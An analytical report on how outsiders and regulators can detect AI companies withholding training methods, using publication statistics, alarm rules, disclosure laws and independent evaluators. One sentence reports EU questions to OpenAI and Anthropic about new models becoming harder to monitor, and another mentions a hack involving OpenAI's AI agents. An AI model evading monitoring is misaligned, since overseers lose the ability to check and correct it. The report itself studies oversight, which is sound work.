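AI companies do not publish lists of the techniques they withhold, so outsiders have to look for indirect signs. They could check which topics a company stops writing about, which of its authors stop publishing, what its technical reports leave out, how long it waits before publishing, which of its techniques outsiders rediscover, and how many papers it publishes relative to its spending. All six can also change for reasons other than secrecy.

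### Topics that a company stops writing about

A company that withholds only its training methods is likely to publish fewer papers on training but keep publishing on other subjects. To look for this pattern, an analyst can sort papers by topic and compare the company with universities, which have less reason to keep methods secret.

Suppose a company's yearly papers on training methods fall from 30 to 12, while university papers on the same subject rise from 300 to 360, a factor of 1.2. If the company had kept pace, it would have published 30 × 1.2 = 36 papers. Its 12 papers are a third of that number, a shortfall of 24.

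Chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large. If papers appear independently, a company that was keeping pace with the universities would show such a fall less than once in a thousand times. But the same proportional gap is much weaker evidence at a company that publishes little. If its count falls from 5 papers to 2 when the analyst expected 6, the probability of a result at least that low is about 16%.

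The company's safety papers offer another comparison, because a paper on how to test a model usually helps rivals less than a paper on how to train one. If safety papers rose from 20 to 24, they kept pace with the universities, and the gap is specific to training methods. If they fell from 20 to 8, the company's papers on both subjects fell by 60%, so it may have cut back on all publishing, or a catalogue may have stopped recording its papers.

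#### What real topic data show

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 generative AI papers released by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. A keyword search and then a language model narrowed these to 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, which a language model sorted into eight topics. Each institution on a joint paper received credit in proportion to its number of authors.

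Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies' share could be higher because they withheld other work or because they did more safety research. For example, a company with the universities' mix, 12 safety papers in every 100, would reach 16% by holding back 25 of the other 88.

The study did not count papers on training methods separately, and they would be hard to extract from its categories. Its definition of safety includes alignment, which covers making a model functional and helpful as well as harmless. An important advance in post-training could therefore count as a safety paper. The data also seem to lack OpenAI's widely cited paper on training models to follow instructions with human feedback, although they include an earlier version.

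Google DeepMind published far fewer generative AI papers in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues suggest that it may have published less for competitive reasons, and that its shift from research laboratory to developer of Gemini probably contributed. But Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also published noticeably less, and three universities are unlikely to have become secretive at the same time. The shared part of the decline more likely reflects a change in OpenAlex, the source of these counts, where the share of AI publications with no known country jumped in 2024.

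The counts are also too small for some of the most important companies. OpenAI accounted for 64 of the papers over more than five years, or about 12 a year on all topics, while Google DeepMind accounted for 969, or about 185 a year. An analyst could therefore look for topic gaps at Google DeepMind, but would struggle to find them at OpenAI or at Anthropic, which had 62 papers. OpenAlex contained none of Anthropic's papers, so the researchers collected them from the company's website.

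#### Problems with the comparison

University output may be a misleading benchmark if AI tools help academics write more papers. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites an estimate that authors who began using AI posted about 36% more papers on arXiv. Other researchers dispute this figure because the estimate counted people as AI users from their first paper flagged by a detector, and people who are already writing more papers are more likely to have one flagged. In the worked example, the gap would remain even if AI tools explained all of the universities' growth, because the company's 12 papers would still be only 40% of the expected 30.

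A gap in the topics a company publishes on could come from hiding embarrassing results rather than a secret method. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, summarising the Financial Times report on Google DeepMind, says the company also blocked papers that compared Gemini unfavourably with its competitors.

### Authors who stop publishing

Researchers who join a company and work on secret methods will probably publish less than before. An analyst can compare how many papers each person published per year before and after the move, but first needs to know how much output normally falls.

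*Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked the papers of 42,000 AI researchers to employment records at the US Census Bureau. The employment records let the team see where researchers worked after they stopped publishing, which a catalogue of papers can't show.

The team compared academics who moved to industry with those who moved to another academic job, accounting for field, age and year. Three years after the move, those who had gone to industry published about 65% fewer papers a year, relative to the comparison group, and received about six times as many patents. They were also 30 percentage points less likely to publish anything in a given year.

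All of these moves took place between 2004 and 2018, before ChatGPT made the field more competitive, so a large fall in publishing was already normal when someone joined a company. Some of the 65% may be withheld research, since companies also had secrets then. The figure can therefore help an analyst detect an increase in withholding, but not measure the total.

Suppose a researcher who used to write four papers a year joins a company. With a 65% fall, we should expect 1.4 papers a year, or 2.8 over two years. If papers appear independently, the chance of none in two years is

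e^(−2.8) = 6%

so about one such recruit in 16 would fall silent without any new secrecy. If ten of them joined and none published for two years, chance would not be a plausible explanation. But the company might have assigned all ten to the same product.

The number of papers per industry researcher was falling long before the recent concern about secrecy. In 2001, 48% of AI researchers worked in industry, which produced about 27% of AI papers. By 2019, the figures were 68% and 32%. The average industry researcher therefore went from about 40% as many papers as the average academic to about 22%:

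- 2001: (27 ÷ 48) ÷ (73 ÷ 52) = 0.40
- 2019: (32 ÷ 68) ÷ (68 ÷ 32) = 0.22

The ratio may have fallen because companies became more secretive, but a simpler explanation is that more graduates published a few papers as students and then took engineering jobs. Akcigit and colleagues count people as researchers from their first paper onwards, even if they later become engineers or managers, so these graduates would lower the ratio.

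Authors can also seem to stop publishing when they have only changed conferences. *The Future of NLP may not be at NLP Conferences* (2026) found that researchers in natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, had moved part of their output from specialist conferences to general machine learning ones. The shift was about the same at every career stage, so an analyst who tracked only the specialist conferences would wrongly conclude that researchers at all stages were publishing less.

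The quality of the papers that companies still publish can't show on its own whether they are withholding methods. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* found that young, highly cited scholars were the most likely to move to industry, and that their later papers tended to be less novel and have less impact. This could happen because companies hold back their best work, or because they recruit people who have just done something impressive, whose next few papers would often be less impressive wherever they worked.

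Outsiders usually cannot see a company's payroll records, but the contributor lists in its technical reports are a partial substitute. They show that someone still works on models there even if that person no longer writes papers.

### Details missing from technical reports

An analyst can also check each technical report against a fixed list of details, such as the amount of training data, the stages of training and how the developer set the rewards. A company has withheld something if it stops giving a detail it used to give, as Meta did with the stages of its training.

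A missing detail may not be a withheld method. A developer that doesn't say how it filtered its data may have found a much better filter, or may use the same one as everyone else. A report can also seem complete but omit an important method. For example, a company can truthfully write that it used reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards successful attempts, and leave out the trick that made it work.

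Missing details are also too common to distinguish between companies. Developers released 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 without training code, so a measure that flags missing code would have flagged 84% of them. Such a measure would be more useful if it flagged only missing details that the same company used to publish or that its close competitors still publish.

A late document can also look like an omission, as with Google's model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust* (2025), the six-page card came out three weeks after a public preview of the model. The lawmakers complained that the finished card gave no substantive detail about outside evaluations. That failure of disclosure concerns safety testing, not how Google trained the model.

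### The delay between using a method and publishing it

A company may use a method privately for months or years before publishing it. Measuring this delay requires knowing when the company first used the method and when it described it publicly. Outsiders can easily find the publication date, but they rarely know the date of first use.

*Towards Industrial Convergence* (Houssard, 2025) measured a different delay, the time from a paper's first preprint to its formal publication. It used a sample of about 9,250 papers from Papers with Code, a website that linked papers to their code.

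| Authors | Share formally published | Average time from preprint to publication |
|---|---|---|
| Academics only | 23.2% | About 1.0 years |
| Academics and company researchers | 14.3% | About 1.2 years |
| Company researchers only | 4.7% | About 1.3 years |

Teams with at least one company author took an average of 1.17 years to get from preprint to formal publication, compared with 0.97 for academics alone, a difference of about ten weeks. This delay is not evidence of withholding, because anyone could read the method as soon as the preprint appeared. Houssard's explanation is that academics depend on formal publications for their careers, while company researchers can be more selective about where they publish. The sample includes only papers listed with code, so it misses the work that companies are most likely to withhold.

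The best evidence of a delay before publication comes from Google DeepMind's own researchers. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), which relays a Financial Times report, says that researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper is worth publishing, and must also wait out a six-month embargo if the paper is strategic. One researcher could not imagine the company releasing the transformer papers today.

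An embargo lowers the number of papers a company publishes only temporarily. Suppose a company publishes five papers a month and then starts delaying each one by six months. Nothing appears for half a year, so its yearly total falls from 60 to 30. The following year, the total returns to 60 as the delayed papers come out. An analyst might conclude that the company had become open again, although it still holds back every paper for six months.

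The average delay can also be misleading because it leaves out methods the company has not yet published. Suppose a company publishes half its methods after three months and the other half after 18, for a true average of 10.5 months. An analyst who studies only methods first used in the past year will find the quick half and report an average of three months. A better measure is the share of methods still unpublished a year after first use, which is 50% for this company. This measure also includes methods the company never publishes. But the analyst still needs to know when each method was first used, which usually requires information from inside the company.

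### Methods that outsiders rediscover

Sometimes another developer works out a withheld method and publishes it. The best-known recent case began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model that writes a long series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before it answers.

OpenAI disclosed that it trained o1 with reinforcement learning and that the model improved with more training and more computing time to answer. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the rewards. It also hid the full chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

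On 20 January 2025, 130 days later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, with open weights and a paper explaining how it had trained the model. The clearest part of the paper describes an experimental version called R1-Zero:

1. DeepSeek started with a pre-trained model and gave it problems with answers that a program could check, such as mathematics and coding problems.
2. The model made several attempts at each problem.
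3. The program scored each attempt, mainly on whether the final answer was right.
4. It then adjusted the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without giving it any human-written examples of reasoning to imitate. Its single-attempt accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71% during training. For R1, DeepSeek added some worked examples at the beginning and more training stages afterwards.

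Rediscovery does not usually prove that the first company used the same method, because two companies can reach similar results in different ways. But in this case Mark Chen, a research leader at OpenAI, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. His statement is unusually good evidence that a company had withheld a particular method, though it leaves open what else OpenAI had kept secret.

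The 130 days are a minimum estimate of how long OpenAI had the method before anyone published it, because OpenAI must have used the method before releasing o1. They are a poor estimate of OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek, which released a preview of its own reasoning model in November 2024 and so had a working method within about ten weeks of o1's release.

It is also hard to know how independent a rediscovery is. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, list several ways a company can learn from a leader. It can read papers, hear rumours, study how the leader's model behaves, train on the model's answers, or learn that something is possible and concentrate its efforts there. OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. If that is true, the time DeepSeek took to find its published method is weaker evidence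 of how hard the method was to find, though the method was still useful to everyone else.

OpenAI had also made this secret easy to notice by releasing a product that could do something new and naming the general approach. A technique that makes training 20% cheaper might change nothing outsiders can see. If someone later published it, outsiders would not know that another company had already used it for years.

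### Papers per unit of research spending or computing power

If a company spends much more on research but publishes the same number of papers, it may be withholding a larger share of its results. An analyst could check this by dividing the company's paper count by its research budget. Few AI companies disclose that budget, but two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to reveal what they spent on computing for research and development when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

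Denain and Wu took these figures from the listing documents and compared them with Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI. They also estimated how much of the money went to the final training runs of released models. The last column in the table shows the remainder, which covers experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models.

| Company | Period | Computing for research and development | Share spent on final training runs | Remainder |
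|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $109 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $189 million |
| OpenAI | 2024 | About $5 billion | 9.6% | About $4.5 billion |

The remainder is the best denominator for withheld methods, because companies find new techniques mainly through experiments. But the shares are uncertain, and Z.ai's figure excludes computing on hardware the company owned or leased.

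Comparing companies by papers per dollar would be unfair. OpenAI's remainder is about 41 times as large as MiniMax's, but that is no reason to expect 41 times as many papers. Larger companies run larger experiments, and an expensive experiment may produce only one paper. A company behind the leaders can also save money by copying what already works.

Comparing one company's papers per chip over time raises a similar problem, because the ratio can fall even if the company publishes more. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025, a 17-fold increase. If OpenAI had published the same number of papers in both years, its papers per chip would have fallen by 94%, and even with five times as many papers in 2025 they would have fallen by about 70%. Around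 half of the 2025 total served customers instead of research, but papers per chip would still have fallen in both cases if that half were excluded.

For other companies, uncertainty about computing power alone could hide a large change in papers per chip. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, so the company's papers per chip are uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

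Spending figures are more useful for checking whether a company is doing less research, as in the study by Arora and colleagues. But a company could spend more on experiments and publish fewer papers on training methods without withholding any methods, because it might have moved its staff to products or started writing blog posts instead of papers.

### What OpenAI's mathematics papers disclose

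In August 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated solutions to ten mathematical problems whose main questions had seen no progress for at least a decade. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, counts 722 papers in OpenAI's release of 6 October, all from a model that the company had not released. That is about 11 times OpenAI's entire output in Strauss and colleagues' data.

OpenAI disclosed a good deal about how it obtained the results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the release includes

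- many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check them
- ten summaries of the model's reasoning
- estimates of the computing power used, which averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking per result
- statistics on how many problems the model attempted.

Companies rarely disclose how many problems their models attempt, which can serve as a denominator for the number of papers they publish. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried about 4,000 problems and that the papers form 372 families of related results. Each family has almost two papers on average, so an analyst who wants to count each study once should probably use 372. An outsider still can't calculate what share of its results OpenAI published without knowing how many attempts succeeded.

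OpenAI disclosed more this time than in August. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, noted then that OpenAI had reported spending less than $2,000 on each solution but had not shared its prompts or said how many problems it had failed to solve. Between the two releases, OpenAI consulted AGMAI, an independent group of mathematicians. AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) uses more than 600 replies from the mathematical community to recommend how companies should release results. The group also asked companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that other researchers cannot use. OpenAI followed some of the advice on releasing results but continued to use an unreleased model.

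OpenAI's announcement does not describe the model's architecture, training data, training stages or rewards. OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* adds only that training began on 28 August and that by 21 September the model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, as well as the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem. The proofs came out at most 39 days after training began, which is very fast for mathematical research. The techniques that made the model so good at mathematics could remain secret for years, and an analyst who used the proofs to measure publication delay would not detect this.

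Like o1, the proofs show that OpenAI can train a model with abilities that published methods had not been known to produce. But outsiders cannot tell from the proofs whether the improvement comes from a new technique, more computing power, or better data.

### Testing a measure on secrets that later came out

An analyst can test a measure on past secrets. Flerov's inference is famous because he was right, but a fair test would also include cases where researchers stopped publishing for other reasons.

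For AI, such a test could work as follows.

1. Collect cases where a company used a method in private and the facts later emerged, through a delayed paper, a court case, former employees or a confirmed rediscovery.
2. For each case, record when the company began using the method and when outsiders learned of it.
3. Choose comparison topics on which, as far as anyone knows, the same companies withheld nothing.
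4. Fix the rule for raising an alarm in advance, for example when a company publishes less than half the expected number of papers.
5. Apply the rule to the publication record as it stood before each secret came out, without telling the people doing the counting which topics were secret.
6. Work out the share of secrets that raised an alarm and the share of comparison topics that did.

The fifth step requires an old copy of the catalogue. In today's catalogue, papers that a company released after the secret came out would fill the gap and could make the measure look worse than it was. Later corrections to authors' listed employers could change the result in either direction.

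Confirmed cases are rare, so the result is uncertain. If the measure detected seven of ten confirmed cases, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate would run from about 40% to 89%. The o1 case would be one of the ten, but the rule would be hard to apply to it because OpenAI publishes few papers.

Secrets that came out may also differ from those that stayed hidden. Many were probably useful enough for rivals to look for, or known to too many people to keep secret. Methods that only a few people knew and nobody rediscovered would not be in the test. Some comparison topics may contain secrets that nobody has discovered, so an alarm that looks false may be correct.

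### How often an alarm would be right

Suppose the test shows that a measure detects 70% of withheld topics and gives a false alarm for 10% of the others. If companies withhold methods on 20 topics out of 100, then on average it gives

- 20 × 70% = 14 correct alarms
- 80 × 10% = 8 false alarms

so 14 ÷ 22, or about 64%, of the alarms are right. It also misses six withheld topics. Among the 78 topics without an alarm, about 8% contain a withheld method.

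The share of alarms that are correct depends heavily on how common withholding is. It would be 27% if companies withheld methods on only 5% of topics, and 82% if they did so on 40%.

An analyst could wait until two measures agree. If topic gaps and silent authors both had these error rates and erred independently, both would flag 9.8 of the 20 withheld topics and only 0.8 of the other 80. About 92% of the joint alarms would then be right, but the analyst would miss about half of the withheld topics. In practice the errors would often coincide. If a company moves a team to product work, both its papers on a topic and their authors disappear from the publication record. If both measures gave false alarms together for 5% of the topics where nothing was withheld, 71% of the joint alarms would be right, not much better than with one measure.

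Even an unreliable measure can help to estimate how much companies withhold overall. In the original example, 22 topics out of 100 raise an alarm. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts a count for known error rates, gives

(0.22 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.12 ÷ 0.60 = 20%

This is the true share of withheld topics, although the analyst cannot tell which eight of the 22 alarms are false. By repeating the estimate each year, the analyst could see whether withholding was becoming more common across the industry, as long as the error rates stayed the same.

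### Ranking the measures

Nobody has yet tested any of the six measures in this way, so their ranking is a judgement. Topic gaps rank first because an analyst can look for them while a method is still secret, using public papers and a comparison group. Rediscovery gives the best evidence about a particular method, but it ranks third because it usually happens late and depends on someone else finding the method. Papers per unit of spending rank last because the ratio falls in any company whose budget grows faster than its number of papers.

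| Rank | Measure | What it can detect | Most likely innocent cause | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Topic gaps | A company withholding work on a whole subject | Staff moved to products, or a catalogue lost papers | Too few papers at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| 2 | Authors who stop publishing | A team that may be working in secret | The normal fall after joining a company | Needs employment records |
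| 3 | Rediscovery by outsiders | A particular method, if the company confirms it | The outsiders invented something different | Misses methods that nobody else finds |
| 4 | Details missing from reports | A detail that a company has stopped disclosing | The document is late, or the technique is ordinary | Cannot show whether the missing detail was new |
| 5 | Delay before publication | Methods that a company holds back temporarily | Slow writing or review | The date of first use is usually secret |
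| 6 | Papers per unit of spending or computing power | Research growing much faster than publication | Experiments became larger and more expensive | Falls even when a company is no more secretive |

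## What would make such series usable for oversight

An overseer is anyone responsible for checking on AI companies, such as a regulator, a parliamentary committee or an independent evaluator. Topic gaps, silent authors and the other measures cannot prove that a company is withholding a method, but an overseer can often act on weaker evidence.

### What an overseer could decide

The least demanding use of a series is to decide where to ask questions. If a company's papers on training fall well behind those of universities, a regulator can ask why. The reason may be harmless, such as the team moving to another product, and then both sides have lost only a few hours. The overseer needs better evidence before an inspection, which can occupy outside experts for weeks and shows the company's secrets to more people.

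In both cases, acting is worthwhile when

chance of finding a withheld method × value of finding it > cost of acting

Suppose that finding a withheld method is worth 20 units, a letter costs 1 and an inspection costs 10. A letter is then worthwhile if the chance that an alarm is right is above 5%, and an inspection if it is above 50%. In the earlier example, 64% of alarms were right when companies withheld methods on 20% of topics, but only 27% were right when they did so on 5%. A letter is therefore worthwhile in both cases, but an inspection only in the first.

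A series that includes companies a disclosure rule does not cover can also help show whether the rule works. Suppose covered companies disclose 20% of the details on a fixed list before a new law and 50% after it, while other companies go from 20% to 35%. The law's effect is then probably closer to 15 percentage points than to 30, because disclosure was rising anyway.

There is still little evidence of this kind. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the European Union's code of practice scored slightly higher in the 2025 transparency index than those that had not. Most of the difference came from topics such as usage policies, which don't cover training. The signatories may also have been more open before they signed, and the index came out eight months before the EU could enforce its rules.

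### Six requirements

1. Follow the same organisations. The overseer should choose them by a written rule, such as every developer that has trained a model above a set amount of computing power. A company should stay on the list even if it stops answering questions, since its silence is part of what the series measures.
2. Use a denominator that means the same thing every year. If a company gives all its engineers the job title "researcher", its papers per researcher will fall overnight.
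3. Overlap the editions when indicators change. For the rewritten transparency index, scoring the nine returning companies under both sets of rules for one year would have taken at most 900 extra judgements (nine companies on 100 indicators each), compared with the 1,300 the team made for the 2025 edition.
4. Publish error rates for each year, from hand-checked samples of that year's documents, so that other people can correct the figures.
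5. Release the results promptly. The 2025 transparency index took its team a year, whereas DeepSeek published its reasoning method 130 days after OpenAI released o1. A yearly series could have missed that whole period of secrecy.
6. Choose the alarm rule before looking at the data. An analyst who follows ten companies on eight topics has 80 series. If each has a 5% chance of looking unusual in a given quarter, about four will do so every time, and it is easy to invent a story for each.

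### An alarm rule for a company's papers

Suppose a company publishes an average of 40 papers a quarter on how to build or train models. If the papers appear independently at a steady rate, the quarterly counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. Here that is √40, or about 6.3. An overseer who wants few false alarms might set the threshold three standard deviations below the average:

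40 − 3 × 6.3 = 21

The alarm therefore goes off in any quarter with 21 papers or fewer.

| True average per quarter | Chance of an alarm in each quarter |
|---|---|
| 40 (no change) | 0.07% |
| 32 (down by a fifth) | 3% |
| 20 (down by half) | 64% |

The rule works well for large changes. If output halves, the chance of at least one alarm within two quarters is about 87%. An overseer who watches ten such companies would get a false alarm only about once every 34 years.

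But the rule often misses smaller changes. If output falls by a fifth, the chance of an alarm within a year is only about 10%. Using yearly totals would raise that chance to about 32%. The expected total is 160, and the alarm would go off at 122 or fewer, which is three standard deviations lower. However, the overseer would have to wait a year for each result.

The rule fails for companies that publish little. When a company averages fewer than nine papers a quarter, the threshold of three standard deviations below the average is negative, so the alarm can never go off. OpenAI published about three generative AI papers a quarter in the data that Strauss and colleagues collected, so it could have stopped publishing altogether without triggering an alarm. Google DeepMind, with about 46 a quarter, published enough for the rule to work.

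#### What conferences do to the counts

Papers do not appear at a steady rate, because researchers finish them for conference deadlines and often post them at the same time. Some of this bunching is predictable. The company's four quarters might usually bring 60, 25, 45 and 30 papers, which still average 40. The alarm would then have a 25% chance of going off in the quietest quarter when nothing has changed, and only a 5% chance of going off in the busiest quarter if output halves. The overseer can fix this by comparing each quarter with the same quarter in earlier years, as long as conference dates stay the same.

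Unpredictable bunching is a bigger problem. A team may submit four related papers together, or none because the project ran late. If the 40 papers arrive as ten independent batches of four, then 21 papers or fewer means five batches or fewer, which happens by chance in about 7% of quarters. The overseer with ten companies would get nearly three false alarms a year instead of one in 34 years.

Lowering the threshold does not solve the problem. If papers come out in batches of four, the standard deviation doubles to 12.6 papers, so a threshold three standard deviations below the average is about two papers. The alarm would then go off only if the company published nothing, which would happen in fewer than 1% of quarters even if the company had halved its output. An overseer should therefore estimate the spread from the company's own past quarterly counts before choosing a threshold, although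 five years of data provides only 20 counts.

### How companies could game a count

Economists know a version of this problem as Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target. A company that knows an overseer is counting its papers can publish more papers that reveal little. Suppose it normally publishes 40 papers a quarter, then withholds the 20 most informative and splits each of the others in two. The count stays at 40. If the overseer's alarm goes off at 21 papers, the company could avoid it by publishing the remaining 20 unsplit and adding two with little content.

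An overseer could make this harder by keeping the threshold confidential. The overseer would still have to choose the rule in advance, but could deposit it with a third party and reveal it later.

Companies can respond to other indicators in the same way. In the 2024 transparency index, much of what companies newly disclosed concerned human labour in creating training data. Several companies earned credit for stating that they used none, which was true and useful but revealed no method. In 2025, all five index companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, scored in the middle of the ranking. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid very low scores but have little reason to aim for high ones.

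Legal deadlines seem to produce similar behaviour. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. Some frameworks lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. An indicator that recorded only whether a framework existed would have missed these weaknesses.

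The measures that are hardest to game depend on something the company does not control. An overseer could pick ten of a company's method papers at random each year and pay outside researchers to implement them. Splitting a study into two papers would not improve the result, and leaving out a vital step would make it worse. With the limit of 40 hours per paper that Gundersen and colleagues used, ten papers would take at most 400 hours. For methods that need thousands of chips, the researchers could try a smaller version, though some methods work only at large scale.

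Rediscovery by outsiders is also hard to game, because a company cannot stop other people from finding its method. A company can easily fill topic gaps with thin papers, and it can make its silent authors reappear by adding their names to other people's work. These measures are still useful, but the overseer should read a random sample of the papers rather than rely only on the count.

### What disclosure laws make public

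Anyone can count publications without permission, and the counts cover companies in every country, including those that a regulator has no power to question. Laws that compel companies to disclose information can reveal methods that no paper describes, but they apply only within one jurisdiction and depend on companies answering truthfully.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What the public sees | What only officials see |
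|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | In force; the code is voluntary | Summary of training content; in some cases a shortened risk report | Full risk report; technical documentation on request |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Safety framework; a report on each new model | Incident reports; summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Safety framework | Incident reports |
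| US voluntary testing framework | Operating, with unpublished terms | Very little | Models before release |

#### The European Union

The code of practice for the EU's AI Act, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply with the Act's rules on general-purpose models. If a company signs the code, the European Commission focuses its enforcement on whether the company follows it. Every provider must also publish a summary of the content used to train its models (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

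Under the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025), companies keep documentation on each model for ten years and give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, the parts it requests. They also give some of it to businesses that build products on the model. The code encourages companies to consider publishing the documentation but does not require them to.

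The code's safety chapter, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), applies to the most capable models. By the time a company puts such a model on the market, it normally has to give the AI Office a Model Report, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The report must include

- a high-level description of how the company trained the model and how this differs from its other models
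- the techniques it intends to use to develop the model over the next six months
- any changes that materially affect the risks, such as new architectures that improve on the state of the art.

This is the nearest thing in current law to a duty to tell someone about withheld methods. But the descriptions can be general, so a company could give the AI Office an accurate report without explaining a withheld method in enough detail for anyone to understand it. The code's examples of changes affecting risk include techniques for distributed training, which spreads the work over separate groups of computers, but not better ways to filter data or set rewards. The public gets only a summary, from which the company may remove sensitive commercial information, and only where the summary is necessary for assessing or reducing risk.

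The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

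The newsletter also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, supported by researchers and two members of the European Parliament. The groups point out that the most demanding obligations depend on what companies declare about themselves, and they want the EU to develop the ability to check claims such as how much computing power a company used. Employees may provide another check, since they can now report violations to the AI Office through a confidential channel.

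#### American states

California's SB 53, a law from September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they manage catastrophic risks. For each new model, they must also publish a report that covers its abilities, intended uses, risk assessments and any outside evaluations, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. These documents can be informative about safety, but they do not have to explain how the developer trained the model.

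Some of the information goes only to California's Office of Emergency Services. Under the state's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the office receives summaries of companies' assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. Brookings explains that developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat to the public. These reports could form a series, but it would have gaps. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that a 2026 hack involving OpenAI's AI agents fell outside the law.

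New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups it with the California and Illinois laws, which also cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. From January 2028, Illinois will go further by requiring frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to commission independent audits of their compliance and publish summaries, according to MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

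#### The federal testing framework

Under a voluntary framework, the federal government can review advanced models before their release. An earlier plan for a mandatory 90-day review became a voluntary 30-day one, according to The Next Web. Semafor reported that the administration told a handful of technology companies in August 2026 that it would not publish the framework. Only participating companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, would see the details, according to the AI Now Institute.

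*Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right asked in September for the framework's release. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing. There is a reasonable case for keeping some test questions secret, because developers could train their models to pass them. But the government could still disclose which models it reviews, what companies must submit, and how many reviews it has completed. Without even a count of reviews, outsiders cannot build a series or tell whether the framework is working.

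### Who controls what outside evaluators publish

Evaluators who work inside a company can see unpublished information and, if their contracts allow it, tell the public what they conclude from it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI made a similar promise days later.

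Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that the private negotiations were less generous, with both companies seeking significant control over publication. The ideas discussed included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. A person with knowledge of past dealings said that what companies consider intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

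According to Stan's summary, the companies still wanted strict control on 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it did not seek to approve whole reports but usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts. Stan also describes a contract, seen by Reuters, that lets evaluators publish confidential details without the companies' consent. The terms therefore seem to vary a lot.

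On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it from the inside. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that Anthropic acknowledges pooled or government funding would be better.

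Publication terms can distort a series even when companies cannot veto the report. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the participating companies had no right to approve the final report. But a company could leave silently before it had approved the use of any of its private information, and METR did not mention every redaction. If the companies with the worst results leave each year, the published average will improve without any company becoming safer or more open. An overseer can prevent this by naming every company that begins an evaluation.

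Redactions can also be an indicator of withholding. In a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR (2026) counted five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR had seen the redacted passages and judged that publishing them would have put Anthropic at some disadvantage without greatly improving the public's understanding of the risks. If every evaluator recorded the number of redactions, the reasons for them and whether it agreed with them, an overseer could see whether companies were withholding more each year. The count alone would not be enough, because a single redaction can cover a word or a chapter.

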